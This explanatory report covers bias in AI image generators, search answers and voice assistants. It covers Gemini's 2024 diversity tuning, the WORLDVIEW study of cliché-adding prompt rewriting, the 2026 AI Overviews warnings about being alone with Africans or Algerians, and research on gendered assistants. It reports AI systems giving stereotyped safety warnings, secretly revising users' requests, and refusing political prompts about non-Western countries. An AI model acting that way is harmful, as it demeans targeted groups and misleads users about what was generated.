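Google didn't describe the tuning in detail. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who had worked at Google, suggested at the time that Google might have been adding words for ethnic diversity to users' requests, which would explain the errors. A rule that added a random ethnicity whenever a request for a person didn't name one would apply to both "a doctor" and "a German soldier in 1943", even though most readers can tell that the second request already limits who could be in the picture.

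Google promised to test extensively before restoring pictures of people, though Raghavan warned that embarrassing results were still possible, according to the AI Incident Database. Co-founder Sergey Brin conceded that the company had "definitely messed up", as reported in Fortune's *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI* (2024). Pictures of people returned in August 2024 with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying customers.

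Later Gemini pictures have the reverse problem. In Roberto Balestri's audit, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, DeepFace classified almost everyone in Gemini Flash 2.5 Image's pictures as white. Google may have dropped its correction for race, or the newer model may behave differently. Either way, the obvious remedy for the failure over historical pictures was to leave historically specific requests alone and keep varying the others, which didn't require making almost everyone white.

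### WORLDVIEW: how rewriting adds clichés

Companies also revise prompts for reasons other than adding diversity. Many image products use a language model to expand short requests into longer ones, and users usually can't see the result or turn the step off. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (September 2026), Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues examined what this step adds, focusing on national culture rather than gender.

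The WORLDVIEW benchmark has 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. It is built from 280 English prompts about everyday matters such as housing, work, politics and family. Each also has 31 versions that name a place and are written in a language spoken there, so "a living room" becomes the Italian for "a living room in Italy". Native speakers checked the translations.

The researchers sent all of the prompts to three commercial systems: OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5, and Google's Imagen 4. All three returned their rewritten prompts to developers, but not to users of the ordinary websites. The two OpenAI systems refused some requests, disproportionately political ones about non-Western or authoritarian countries.

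To see which places the systems treated as the default, the researchers turned each rewritten prompt into an embedding and calculated

M = 1 − cos(e₀, e₁)

where e₀ is the embedding of the rewritten prompt with no place and e₁ that of the version with one. A low M means that naming the place changed little. The United States scored lowest on all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, scored as high as 0.47.

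Some of that difference could come from language, since the prompts with no place were in English. But Germany came third, ahead of Australia and India, whose prompts were also in English, so language can't explain the whole order. A high score isn't necessarily bad either. A living room in Cairo should look different from one in Chicago. The words that the systems added are better evidence:

| Place named in the prompt | Words that the systems typically added |
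|---|---|
| Finland | snow, pine, northern, birch |
| Switzerland | alps, chalet, chocolate, fondue |
| Saudi Arabia | desert, thobe (a long robe), palm, islamic |
| Egypt | pyramid, sphinx, pharaonic, hieroglyph |
| Mexico | sombrero, mariachi, cactus, tacos |

Finland got its snow and pines even in prompts about advertising, politics or family life. For the Swiss and Nordic versions, at least one of the ten most distinctive words turned up in 77–96% of the rewritten prompts. (Any single word may have been much rarer.)

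Urman and colleagues averaged this spread with the share of the added vocabulary that was distinctive of the place, and called the result a "flattening" score. They argue that a place has been flattened only if both values are high, but the average can be high even when one of them is low. A place with 18% distinctive vocabulary and 90% spread scores 0.54, while a place with 45% and 55% scores 0.50. Switzerland came near the top this way, with a low value on one of the two. The ranking is therefore less reliable than the lists of words.

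### Separating the rewriting from the image model

A kangaroo in an image of an Australian kitchen could come from the rewritten prompt or from the image model's own associations. Comparing finished images can't show which, so Urman and colleagues gave the original and rewritten prompts from GPT-Image to two open image models that have no rewriting step, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev, and kept every other setting the same. Any consistent difference between the two sets of images then had to come from the change in wording.

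The researchers limited this test to English prompts about the US, the UK, Australia and India, because the language of a prompt also affects the image. Another model described each image, and the researchers compared the descriptions. Rewriting the prompts raised the average flattening score from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 for Flux.

Most of the words that were distinctive only without rewriting had nothing to do with culture, although the original scores look high. The clichés appeared mostly with the rewritten prompts, including "outback" and "kangaroo" for Australia, "cobblestone" and "pub" for the UK, and "marigold" and "taj" for India. Rewriting made 13 to 15 terms per model significantly more common and only one or two rarer.

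India was a partial exception. Both image models drew bindis (forehead marks) and dhotis (wrapped lower garments) even when given the original prompts, and rewriting the prompts added more clichés. Removing the rewriting step would therefore solve only part of the problem for Indian users.

The experiment is persuasive evidence that this rewriting causes stereotyped images, but it has two main gaps. The researchers had to use other companies' image models because GPT-Image doesn't let anyone skip its rewriting, and OpenAI's own image model might respond differently. They also didn't test a rewriter that added just as much detail without the clichés, so the results count against OpenAI's rewriter but not against rewriting in general. A smaller test with Swiss prompts in three languages also found that rewriting had an effect beyond that of translation.

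For DALL-E 3, Imagen and GPT-Image, 33–46% of the distinctive words in the image descriptions were already distinctive in the rewritten prompts. More than half were not, which suggests that the image models also play a large role. The same method could show whether rewriting prompts makes the nurses in images more likely to be female, but WORLDVIEW didn't test this.

### Google's AI in August 2026

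In August 2026 Google faced another outcry, this time over text. It began with AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of Google's search results, though news reports described it as a Gemini controversy. In *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups of People*, Tangermann and Christian (2026) followed up a Reddit user's discovery on 20 August. When they searched for "I'm alone with an African", the answer included advice to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. A search about an Indian brought similar advice, while the same search about a Briton brought a suggestion of tea.

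Google replied the same day that the results were "not what they should be". Drecksler (2026) reports in *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews that told users to call 911* that Google later blamed the word "alone" for triggering a safety warning. The searches about nationality soon gave neutral answers, but a search about a person from Virginia Beach, an American city, still produced the warning.

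The Virginia Beach result suggests that "alone" really was a trigger, but it doesn't explain why the warning appeared for Africans and not for Britons. The named group must have affected whether the system treated the situation as dangerous, which is the stereotype people were complaining about.

The fix also failed to cover other versions of the search. On 23 August the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video in which she searched in French. Her search about being alone with an Italian brought up Italian charm, while the one about an Algerian brought up the numbers for the police. Hajdari (2026) reports in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* that by 26 August the same searches produced requests for more context or generic replies. In October, Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026) described the same pattern in Russian, with a contrast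 between Belarusians and Avars, a mostly Muslim people from the Caucasus. Life.ru receives state funding and is a weak source, but its report fits a repair that worked for some wordings and not others.

None of these reports measured how often the warnings appeared. Mitra (2026), in *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, got a hostile answer about Muslims but not about Christians or Hindus. Mitra, who researches search engines, notes that results probably vary by place, time and user, and perhaps at random. Not all the answers followed the stereotype. Hajdari reports that a search about a Haitian returned an answer saying that nationality made no difference.

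Other companies' chatbots had the problem too. In *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude présentent des biais racistes*, written for the French site Next, Saliou (2026) tried similar prompts on the three chatbots. All three favoured Western nationalities over several African ones and treated Roma people as dangerous. Only Gemini responded to the bare statement, while ChatGPT and Claude needed a direct question.

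After an earlier complaint about AI Overviews giving different answers to people wanting a white doctor and people wanting a Black one, Google had instead blamed a website that the answer drew on, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* reports. Both explanations may be true, but the person reading the answer could see neither a source website nor a safety trigger.

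### What should a correction aim for?

Suppose a developer can control the share of women among generated engineers exactly. The choice of target makes a large difference to what each user sees, even though no user sees the overall share. If a product returns four independent pictures per request, the chance that all four show men is:

| Target | Women among engineers | Chance of four men |
|---|---|---|
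| Equal split | 50% | 6% |
| US workforce | 19.3% | 42% |
| No correction (recent Stable Diffusion audit) | about 4% | 85% |

Critics of enforced diversity object first that it is deceptive, because the company secretly changes the user's request. When the subject is historical, the result is also false. A picture of a Black Nazi soldier, for example, misrepresents both the Nazis and the people they persecuted. Refusing to draw white people while drawing others would also be unequal treatment, whatever the motive. Even for a neutral prompt, an equal split between men and women can mislead, because someone who knew engineering only from such pictures might conclude that the profession no longer had a shortage of women.

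These are good objections to what Gemini did in 2024, but they don't show that leaving a model alone is neutral. Developers choose the data, the filters, the post-training and the settings, and two companies' choices gave Gemini and GPT Image opposite gender defaults. A model that draws 96% of engineers as men is also inaccurate. Critics of uncorrected defaults add that a white user who types "a person" usually gets someone who looks like them, whereas a Black user may have to ask for that every time.

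Matching each group's real-world share answers the objection that the pictures are false, but developers must choose which population to match. The US workforce is an odd standard for a user in Nigeria. Matching the user's country seems more sensible, and it would also reduce the tendency to default to America. WORLDVIEW shows how that could go wrong, because the systems it tested were given the country and often produced souvenir-like clichés. Guessing the user's race or gender in order to match it would be worse, since the company would have to classify its customers.

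Showing users the rewritten prompt and letting them edit it would answer the strongest objection on each side. People who dislike added diversity could remove it, and people who dislike the default could see what produced it. Developers would still need a target for representation, because many users will accept the first result. After the 2024 episode, Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, asked whether technology companies should decide what representation looks like.

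### What governments require

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the AI models the US government buys, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" among the practices it opposes. Its example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, which clearly refers to Gemini.

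The order directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful when asked for facts and that don't favour "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on how to put these principles into contracts.

The order makes an exception for judgements that the user asked for or can readily see, and it lets sellers comply partly by disclosing their system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its model. Secretly adding "female" to a request for an engineer is therefore much riskier for a seller than offering a visible diversity setting. The order does not cover products sold to the public, though a company may not want to maintain a separate version for the government. It sets no target for how often a group should appear when a prompt is neutral, and it is unclear whether its truthfulness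 requirement would count against a model that draws almost every engineer as a man.

The European Union's AI Act addresses the opposite risk, that systems will discriminate if developers don't correct them. For high-risk uses such as hiring, developers must check their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to reduce them. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data such as people's ethnic origin to find and correct bias. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

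The Act's bias rules are mainly about allocative harm. They cover a tool that ranks job applicants, but usually not an ordinary image generator, even if most of the nurses it depicts are women. A company that sells a hiring tool in both Europe and the US could face both the Act's rules and US procurement rules. Correcting a tool that marks down women's résumés should satisfy both, but raising women's scores to reach an equal split could break the US rules and perhaps European discrimination law.

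## How commercial assistants have been gendered

A company's staff choose a digital assistant's name and voice, and for the first generation of assistants they also wrote many of the replies. If such an assistant fits a stereotype of women as obliging helpers, the cause is mostly design, whereas a developer can blame training data for a skewed picture of a nurse.

### Name, voice, persona and script

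Designers can give an assistant a gender through its name, voice, scripted replies and persona (the character they have in mind). Four assistants dominated the early US market, together accounting for 92.4% of smartphone assistant use, according to Brookings' *How AI bots and voice assistants reinforce gender bias*. Leah Fessler (2017), a journalist at Quartz, researched their names and asked each one about its gender.

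| Assistant | Origin of the name | Default voice at launch | Reply about its gender in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri (Apple) | Old Norse for "a beautiful woman who leads you to victory" | Female | "I am genderless like cacti" |
| Alexa (Amazon) | The library of Alexandria | Female | "I'm female in character" |
| Cortana (Microsoft) | A character in the *Halo* video games who appears as a nearly naked woman | Female | "technically I'm a cloud of infinitesimal data computation" |
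| Google Assistant | No human name | Female | "I'm all inclusive" |

(Fessler tested Google Assistant on the Google Home speaker.)

The four channels sometimes give conflicting cues about an assistant's gender. Siri was scripted to say it had no gender, but it said so in a woman's voice. Google avoided giving its assistant a human name but launched it with a single female voice, known as "Holly" (9to5Google, 2019).

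Assistants with female voices can also have different personas. An Amazon spokesperson told Fessler that Alexa had the traits of "a strong female colleague, family member, or friend", such as being funny, supportive and kind. Deborah Harrison, who wrote lines for Cortana, said in 2016 that her team had tried to avoid making Cortana subservient because of what people expect of women in assistant roles.

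The default voice was not female everywhere. The first British version of Siri had a male voice, according to GearBrain. In 2019 Siri still defaulted to a male voice in Arabic, French, Dutch and British English, 9to5Mac (2019) reports. In 2020 Brookings counted 41 language settings for Siri, of which 34 offered both a male and a female voice. About 27 of those 34 defaulted to the female voice. Google Assistant had only a male voice in Italian and Korean until September 2019, according to Business Insider's *A UN study suggested it's sexist for voice assistants like Siri*.

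The usual description of assistants as "female by default" therefore fits American English best. It is unclear why the other languages differed. Apple gave no explanation when Business Insider asked why Siri had launched with a female voice.

### The companies' reasons

Amazon and Microsoft both said they had chosen the voice that suited users. Daniel Rausch, then head of Amazon's smart-home division, told Business Insider that the company's research had found a woman's voice more "sympathetic" and better received. Amazon had tested male and female voices, according to The Star's *Gender issue* (2017). A Microsoft spokeswoman said a female voice was "the stronger choice" for a helpful and trustworthy assistant (Blakemore, *Why do so many virtual assistants have female voices?*, 2024).

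These statements are hard to assess without knowing which voices people compared and how large the preference was. If Amazon's best female recording was better acted than its best male one, the test would be weak evidence about gender. Outside research partly supports the companies. In a study described in Indiana University's *Alexa, Siri, Cortana*, men and women both said they preferred female synthetic voices, but an indirect test found the preference only in women.

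People may prefer a female voice in an assistant for the same reason they expect a secretary to be a woman, so even a strong preference wouldn't rule out a stereotype. Fessler quotes the technology writer Jessi Hempel, who thinks people hear women's voices as helping them solve a problem and men's as telling them the answer. If Hempel is right, the companies were both following their customers' preferences and reproducing a stereotype.

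A company also influences which voice people hear by setting a default, since many users never change it. Fessler admits she kept Siri's female voice partly out of laziness.

Google gave a technical reason for its assistant's female voice. Brant Ward, a product manager for Google Assistant, told Business Insider that the company had wanted a male voice from the start, but that its text-to-speech technology worked better with female ones. Early systems reproduced a limited range of frequencies, which made higher voices easier to understand, and engineers had gradually tuned the systems to female voices. On this account, male voices sounded worse partly because developers had chosen female ones earlier.

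Fessler dismisses similar claims about pitch and small loudspeakers as myths, but gives no measurements. British Siri and Google's Italian and Korean assistants had male voices, which shows that male voices were usable, but not that they were as clear as female ones or that Google had an equally good one in English. The technical argument for female voices became much weaker once Google adopted WaveNet, a newer speech-generation method that made it easier to add voices of any kind.

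### What the assistants replied to sexual insults

Fessler mainly tested the assistants' scripted replies. She directed sexual comments, insults and demands at all four assistants, repeated them to see whether the replies changed, and sorted the results. The assistants mostly evaded the remarks. They sometimes joked, flirted or thanked her, and rarely objected.

Siri's first reply to "You're a bitch" was "I'd blush if I could". Alexa's was "Well, thanks for the feedback". Cortana often ran a web search, and Google Home usually failed to understand. Siri said "Stop" to remarks such as "You're hot" only after Fessler had repeated them eight times in a row. Repeating harmless statements such as "You are a giraffe" didn't have this effect, so the reply was not a general response to repetition.

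That check is good evidence that Apple's writers had anticipated sexual remarks and decided how Siri should handle them, but it doesn't show their motives. Fessler suggests that male developers preferred jokes to serious replies, but the companies rejected this, and writers trying to avoid annoying customers would have produced similar scripts. She also doesn't report comparing the replies with those given by a male voice. If British Siri's male voice gave the same replies, Apple hadn't written them specially for a woman, although they may still have sounded more submissive in a woman's voice.

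A year later, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2018) ran a larger test in *#MeToo*. They drew on 360,000 conversations between US customers and a chatbot that their university had entered in a competition, and estimated that about 4% included sexually explicit remarks from the user. They used a random sample of these remarks to write 35 prompts, which ranged from "What is your gender?" to insults and demands for sex. They put the prompts to the four commercial assistants, four older chatbots that follow written rules, several that had learned from data, and six "adult" chatbots built to encourage sexual conversation.

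This produced 689 replies, which two annotators sorted into three broad groups.

| Group | Kinds of reply | Share of all replies |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical | Garbled or irrelevant answers, search results, "I don't know", no answer | 40.5% |
| Negative | Refusing, deflecting, telling the user off, insulting the user back | 26.1% |
| Positive | Answering directly, joking, flirting | 33.4% |

Flirting made up 22% of the replies, but most of it came from the adult chatbots, so the table doesn't show how Siri or Alexa behaved. Except for Siri, the commercial assistants mostly gave no answer, offered search results or said that they didn't know. Despite its reputation for flirting, Siri most often told the user off for insults.

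Apple may have changed some replies between the two tests, and the researchers also judged replies differently. When Fessler asked Siri for sex, it told her that she had "the wrong sort of assistant", which she thought implied that the request would be reasonable with another kind of assistant. Cercas Curry and Rieser classified almost the same line as a humorous refusal, which they counted as a negative response. Their two annotators agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.66), but both were Western women of similar age, and the researchers planned to repeat the work with a wider group.

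Cercas Curry and Rieser also trained their own chatbot on 20,000 pairs of Reddit comments and replies, after filtering out profanity. It still gave answers that could pass for flirting. When asked about the size of its breasts, it replied "How about you ask me?" The researchers conclude that such answers seem flirtatious because people read that meaning into innocuous sentences, not because the data is biased.

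This explains that example well, but it is too broad as a conclusion. Removing swear words doesn't remove stereotypes, and Reddit users can flirt without swearing. A fairer test would compare the chatbot with a copy trained on the unfiltered comments. The example does show that an assistant can seem flirtatious even when nobody has written flirtatious lines for it.

### What UNESCO documented and what it inferred

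UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, made these replies famous in May 2019 with a report called *I'd Blush If I Could*, which relied on Fessler's test for its account of them. Siri had several replies to insults, including "There's no need for that", and Apple had replaced the one quoted in the title by the time the report appeared. UN News' *Are robots sexist?* therefore overstates when it calls that reply Siri's "standard answer" to insults.

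The report's account of the products themselves was well supported. Most leading assistants had female names and voices in their largest markets, and their scripts had tolerated abuse. In an interview for the University of Bern's *Can artificial intelligence be unbiased?* (2024), Gülser Corat, who was UNESCO's director for gender equality at the time of the report, said that over 90% of voice assistants in 2019 had female voices, names and personas. That percentage must depend on how one counts an assistant like Siri, which was male by default in some languages.

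UNESCO inferred that the pattern resulted from a shortage of women in technical teams, reporting that women were 12% of AI researchers and 6% of software developers. Brookings gives 18.7% for software developers in the US, so the second figure depends on who is counted. The shortage and the use of female voices could occur together without one causing the other, and the companies' market research is another possible cause. To test UNESCO's explanation, researchers would need to compare assistants made by teams with different shares of women.

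Cortana is weak evidence that the gender of an assistant's writers affects how it responds to abuse. Harrison's team had thought about subservience in advance, and Fessler ranked Cortana as the assistant that resisted abuse most. But this is one product, and its writers' attention to the problem may have mattered more than their gender.

The report's other inference was about society. Corat said that the assistants' "hardwired subservience" affects how people speak to female voices and how women express themselves. This is a claim about listeners, so an inventory of voices and scripts cannot establish it. News coverage often failed to distinguish this inference from the report's findings. The World Economic Forum's *Hey Siri, you're sexist, finds UN report on gendered technology* (2019), for example, presented the reinforcement of stereotypes as a finding.

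UNESCO recommended that companies stop making assistants female by default and program them to discourage abusive language. It also called for more training in advanced digital skills for women and girls. A company could make the first two changes without hiring anyone, and neither depends on UNESCO's theory about technical teams.

### New scripts and more voices

Amazon had already added a "disengagement mode" to Alexa in spring 2017, according to Quartz's *Apple and Amazon are under fire for Siri and Alexa’s responses*. The mode answered sexually explicit questions with replies such as "I'm not going to respond to that". The company said it didn't want to perpetuate negative stereotypes of women.

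Brookings repeated some of Fessler's remarks in July 2020. The replies to "You're a bitch" had all changed:

| Assistant | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Siri | "I'd blush if I could" (first of several replies) | "I won't respond to that" |
| Alexa | "Well, thanks for the feedback" | A dismissive noise |
| Cortana | "Well, that's not going to get us anywhere" | "Moving on" |
| Google Assistant | "My apologies, I don't understand" | "Please don't talk to me that way" |

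Gendered Innovations, a Stanford University project, criticises the revised assistants for deflecting abuse without ever saying "no" or calling it inappropriate. This criticism fits Siri's 2019 reply, "I don't know how to respond to that", but it fits the replies of a year later less well. By then Siri answered a request for sex with "No", and Google Assistant's new reply plainly objected to the insult. Replies to compliments changed less, and Alexa and Google Assistant still thanked a user who called them pretty.

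Companies also added voices. Google Assistant gained a male voice in 2017 and eight more voices in 2018, when Google began to name its voices after colours. In *New voices for your Google Assistant in nine countries*, Ward (2019) announced a second voice for nine languages or varieties of English. New users in those countries had an equal chance of getting the "red" voice or the "orange" one.

Random assignment balances the voices heard by users who keep the default, which a longer menu doesn't do. Suppose an assistant has equal numbers of male and female voices but a female default. If 80% of users keep the default and the rest choose evenly, 90% of users hear a female voice. With a random default, about half do. Ward also reported that many people switch from the voice they have been using, which suggests that some of the apparent preference for the original voice was habit.

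Cortana got its first male voice in 2020. In April 2021, Apple announced that Siri "no longer has a default voice" and that users would choose one when they set up a device (Apple, 2021). The company presented this as part of its commitment to diversity and inclusion. Siri then had two male and two female voices in American English, according to The Conversation. Apple also stopped labelling voices by gender, Blakemore reports, and later offered a gender-neutral voice recorded by a member of the LGBTQ+ community.

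Amazon was the last of the large companies to add a male-sounding voice. It called this voice "new" and the female one "original", as iClarified reports, and let users wake the assistant with "Ziggy" instead of "Alexa". The labels were accurate, but they presented the female voice as the real Alexa and the male one as a variation.

A voice can also avoid sounding clearly male or female. Q, a synthetic voice developed in Denmark, combines recordings of gender-fluid people and stays between 145 and 175 hertz, a range that listeners find hard to classify, according to Gendered Innovations. An assistant with a neutral voice may still seem gendered, however, since Blakemore describes an experiment in which people assigned a gender to such a voice.

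### Assistants in late 2026

In January 2026, an article from the University of Technology Sydney said that AI assistants "almost always default to female". That claim is out of date for Siri and leaves out Google's random assignment of voices, but still seems true of Alexa.

In June 2026, Apple (2026) introduced Siri AI, a rebuilt assistant that can hold a conversation. On newer devices, users can adjust how fast and how expressively it speaks. Apple's announcement does not mention a return to a default voice. A test version released in August had seven American voices and four British ones, according to MacRumors' *Latest iOS 27 Beta Expands Siri AI Voice Customization* (2026), but eight American voices according to Mayo's *The new iOS 27 beta further expands Siri voice customization options*. Neither article gives a breakdown of the voices by gender.

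Amazon kept more of the old design in Alexa+, its rebuilt assistant. Alexa+ has four feminine and four masculine voices (Tom's Guide, *Alexa+ now lets you customize its personality*). The default seems to be "Feminine 1, upbeat", according to an ArcaMax columnist, who found it faster and perkier than the original. The voice closest to the original is now "Feminine 2, relaxed" (Amazon, *Personalize Alexa's Voice Responses*).

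Amazon also lets users choose a personality: Brief, Chill, Sweet or Sassy. Each combines settings for expressiveness, emotional openness, formality, directness and humour, and works with any of the eight voices, so users can give a male or female voice any of these styles. But Amazon's announcement still refers to Alexa as female, saying that the styles don't change "her capabilities", even though users can choose a male voice.

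Google built new voices for Gemini, its current AI assistant, from recordings of voice actors. Françoise Beaufays, who led the work, told Fast Company Middle East that her boss had asked for voices that sounded "awesome", whereas the older assistant's voices had been designed to give clear instructions. The name Gemini doesn't suggest a woman, but the first voice a user hears may.

ChatGPT's name is also neutral, but one of its voices caused a dispute in 2024. The actress Scarlett Johansson, who voiced a man's digital assistant and love interest in the film *Her*, had refused to let OpenAI use her voice, and objected that the company had used a very similar one. OpenAI withdrew the voice, which it said another actress had recorded. The dispute was about Johansson's control of her own voice, and doesn't show that ChatGPT as a whole had a female persona, since users could pick other voices.

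Companion characters differ from general assistants because customers pay for the persona. A general assistant can set a timer without having a gender, but gender is part of what a virtual girlfriend offers. Choosing a default gender at random would make little sense for a companion product, so it is more useful to examine how its male and female characters behave.

A language model composes most of the newer assistants' replies, which makes it harder to separate the effects of design from those of data. A flirtatious answer could come from training text, post-training or the instructions behind a style like Sweet. The replies that Fessler and Brookings collected are little evidence of how Siri AI or Alexa+ respond. A new test would need to repeat each remark many times, in several voices and styles, and report how often each kind of answer appeared.

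### Equal numbers of voices, unequal portrayals

A voice can carry a stereotype whatever words it speaks. *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice* (Ross, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) studies this on ElevenLabs, a commercial platform that sells synthetic speech. In 2025 its website prominently featured "seductive" and "sultry" voices, nearly all of them female. The site later offered two male and two female voices in each such category, which looks like equal treatment.

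The researchers took the most popular male and female voice from three sexualised categories, such as "The midnight enchantress" and "The velvet gentleman". They added four ordinary voices, such as a news anchor and a documentary narrator. All the voices read a neutral passage that speech researchers often use, and the sexualised voices also read the flirtatious script from the website.

The listeners were 120 people in the US and Canada, recruited in four groups according to their gender and whom they were attracted to. Each listener heard 30 clips and chose three adjectives for each from a list of 36. The researchers had classed the adjectives in advance as positive, negative, dominant, submissive or sexual, and some words belonged to two classes.

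Across all the clips, listeners chose dominant and positive words more often for male voices, and submissive and sexual words more often for female ones. They chose negative words about equally often for both. Comparing the two texts is most revealing because it separates the sound of a voice from the words spoken.

| Sexualised voices reading | Sexual words chosen for female voices | Sexual words chosen for male voices |
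|---|---|---|
| The flirtatious script | 57% | 46% |
| The neutral passage | 36% | 18% |

The list included five sexual words, so someone picking at random would choose one 14% of the time. With the neutral passage, listeners chose sexual words for the male voices at close to that rate, but the female voices still sounded sexual to them. They most often called two of the three male voices confident, serious and intense when reading this passage. They described two of the three female voices as "seductive", "sensual" and "intimate" with either text.

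The prompts used to create the voices help to explain this. All three prompts for the sexualised female voices included the word "breathy", and two included "honeyed". The prompts for the male voices included "smooth" and "like aged whiskey". A breathy delivery makes any sentence sound intimate, whereas a deep, slow voice can suit a flirtation or a documentary. The unequal portrayal therefore came partly from the words the prompt writers chose, and didn't depend on the speech model having learned a stereotype.

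Of listeners' 280 written comments, 143 were negative. People called several male voices dull, and a few called them threatening or predatory. They more often described the female voices as annoying, uncomfortable or trying too hard. Men attracted only to women chose more sexual words and fewer negative ones for the sexualised female voices than the other groups did. A company that tested its voices mainly on such men could easily miss how much other people disliked the voices.

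The study had a small sample, with only three sexualised voices of each gender. Its statistical analysis allowed for differences between listeners but not between individual voices, so one unusually breathy female voice could strongly affect the results. Some findings also aren't independent, because the word classes overlapped. "Confident", for example, counted as both positive and dominant. The study is good evidence about these popular voices but weaker evidence about ElevenLabs' whole catalogue, and it didn't test Siri, Alexa or any companion app.

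Even so, it shows why counting voices is a poor way to measure equality. Two men and two women are an equal split but, as with the pictures of nurses and engineers, the totals don't show who gets which role. Auditors of Alexa+ or Siri would need to have the male and female voices read the same sentences, then ask listeners which sounded like the one in charge.

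## Experiments on how people treat gendered assistants

The listeners in the ElevenLabs study described the voices but didn't have to trust them, pay them or take their advice. To study those reactions, researchers give people assistants that differ only in gender, then compare how people treat them. The best-known early experiment used desktop computers that played recorded speech.

### Forty people and three computers

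In *Are Machines Gender Neutral?*, Nass, Moon and Green (1997) had 40 people use three computers in turn. The first, a tutor, read out facts about computers, love and relationships. The second tested what people had learned. The third, an evaluator, reviewed their answers and commented on the tutor's performance, mostly with praise. The tutor and the evaluator each had a male or a female voice, and each used the same script in either voice.

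The ratings followed three stereotypes. Participants thought the tutor taught love and relationships better, and computers worse, when it had a female voice. They found the evaluator less friendly when it had a female voice, which fits a belief that women shouldn't judge others. They rated the tutor as more competent after a male voice had praised it than after a female voice had. When asked later, they said the gender of the voices had made no difference.

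Nass and his colleagues explained results like these with the "computers are social actors" theory. It holds that people apply social rules to a machine that gives a few human cues, such as speech, even though they know it isn't a person. The voice suggests a gender, and people use that gender to form expectations about what the speaker knows and how it should behave. The psychologist Chris Mayhorn made a similar point to Blakemore, saying that people who hear a voice "end up almost automatically using social norms".

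The experiment doesn't fully establish this. The voices were recordings of real people, so participants may have been judging the speakers instead of the machines. Only about 20 people heard each kind of voice in each role, which is too few for a precise estimate.

The replication record is patchy, partly because later researchers have mostly designed new experiments instead of repeating this one. Heyselaar (2023) repeated another early experiment behind the theory, in which people had rated a computer more kindly when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, and no longer found this effect. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* suggests that people may treat only new kinds of technology socially. The experiment tested politeness, not gender, but its result is a reason to rely more on experiments with recent assistants.

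### Liking a female voice and believing it

Some further evidence supports the companies' claim that customers preferred female voices. Blakemore cites a 2020 survey in which most men and most women wanted a female voice on their smart speaker, although a local accent also affected how credible they found a speaker of either gender. In a study that Mayhorn co-wrote, people trusted a female voice more for advice about medication and thought female voices "more benevolent". Psychologists call this favourable stereotype the "women-are-wonderful" effect.

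Advice about medication is close to nursing, so the result may not apply to assistants that do other tasks. In *Gender and Task Alignment Influences the Credibility of Feminine but Not Masculine AI*, Videira and DeAndrea (2026) asked participants to rate the competence, trustworthiness and goodwill of assistants that appeared male or female and performed a stereotypically masculine or feminine task.

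Participants showed no overall preference for female assistants. Assistants they saw as very feminine were the most credible of all on feminine tasks and the least credible on masculine ones. The credibility of assistants they saw as masculine didn't depend on the task.

An invented example shows how a stereotype can disappear from an average. Suppose people rate credibility from 1 to 7:

| Assistant | Feminine task | Masculine task | Average |
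|---|---|---|---|
| Seen as feminine | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Seen as masculine | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A researcher who reported only the last column would conclude that gender made no difference. Testing only the feminine task would show that people preferred female assistants, and a company could cite that finding in good faith.

A weakness of the study is that the researchers controlled whether an assistant appeared male or female, but not how feminine each participant thought it was. Someone who holds strong gender stereotypes may be more likely both to see an assistant as very feminine and to distrust it with a masculine task. The pattern could therefore partly reflect differences between participants rather than the effect of a more feminine design.

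Some experiments find that whether an assistant has a gender affects people's perceptions more than which gender it has. Brünker, Hofeditz and Lekscha (2025), in *How Social Cues Influence the Perception of AI-based Conversational Agents*, divided 179 people among three conditions in a digital work setting. Gender cues made an assistant seem more likeable and competent, with no difference between male and female assistants. If that result is right, companies have a commercial reason to give an assistant a gender, but not to make it female rather than male.

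### Sharing money with Johan and Johanna

Some researchers ask participants to divide real money, because participants lose nothing by giving a high or low rating. *There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) describes an experiment in which 189 people did office tasks in virtual reality with the help of AI assistants. The assistant was an ordinary chatbot, a desktop robot with no face or movement, or a human-looking avatar that sat beside the participant. The male version was called Johan and the female version Johanna, and both used the same underlying technology.

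The press widely reported that people paid Johanna, an AI assistant presented as a woman, 10.25% less than Johan, one presented as a man. According to Loupia (2026), in *Une IA présentée comme une femme reçoit 10 % d’argent en moins*, Johan helped 93 people and Johanna 96. Each person had 4 Swiss francs to share with the assistant, and Johanna received an average of 42 centimes less.

The headline is misleading. The 10.25% must be a share of the whole 4 francs, allowing for rounding. If 42 centimes were 10.25% of Johan's pay, he would have received about 4.10 francs, which is more than there was to share. The gap relative to his pay was therefore larger than 10.25%. If he received half the money, for example, Johanna received 1.58 francs to his 2, or 21% less.

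The gap is also uncertain, and how uncertain depends on how much the payments varied from person to person. If they had a standard deviation of 1 franc, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 13 to 71 centimes. If it were 1.5 francs, the interval would just include zero.

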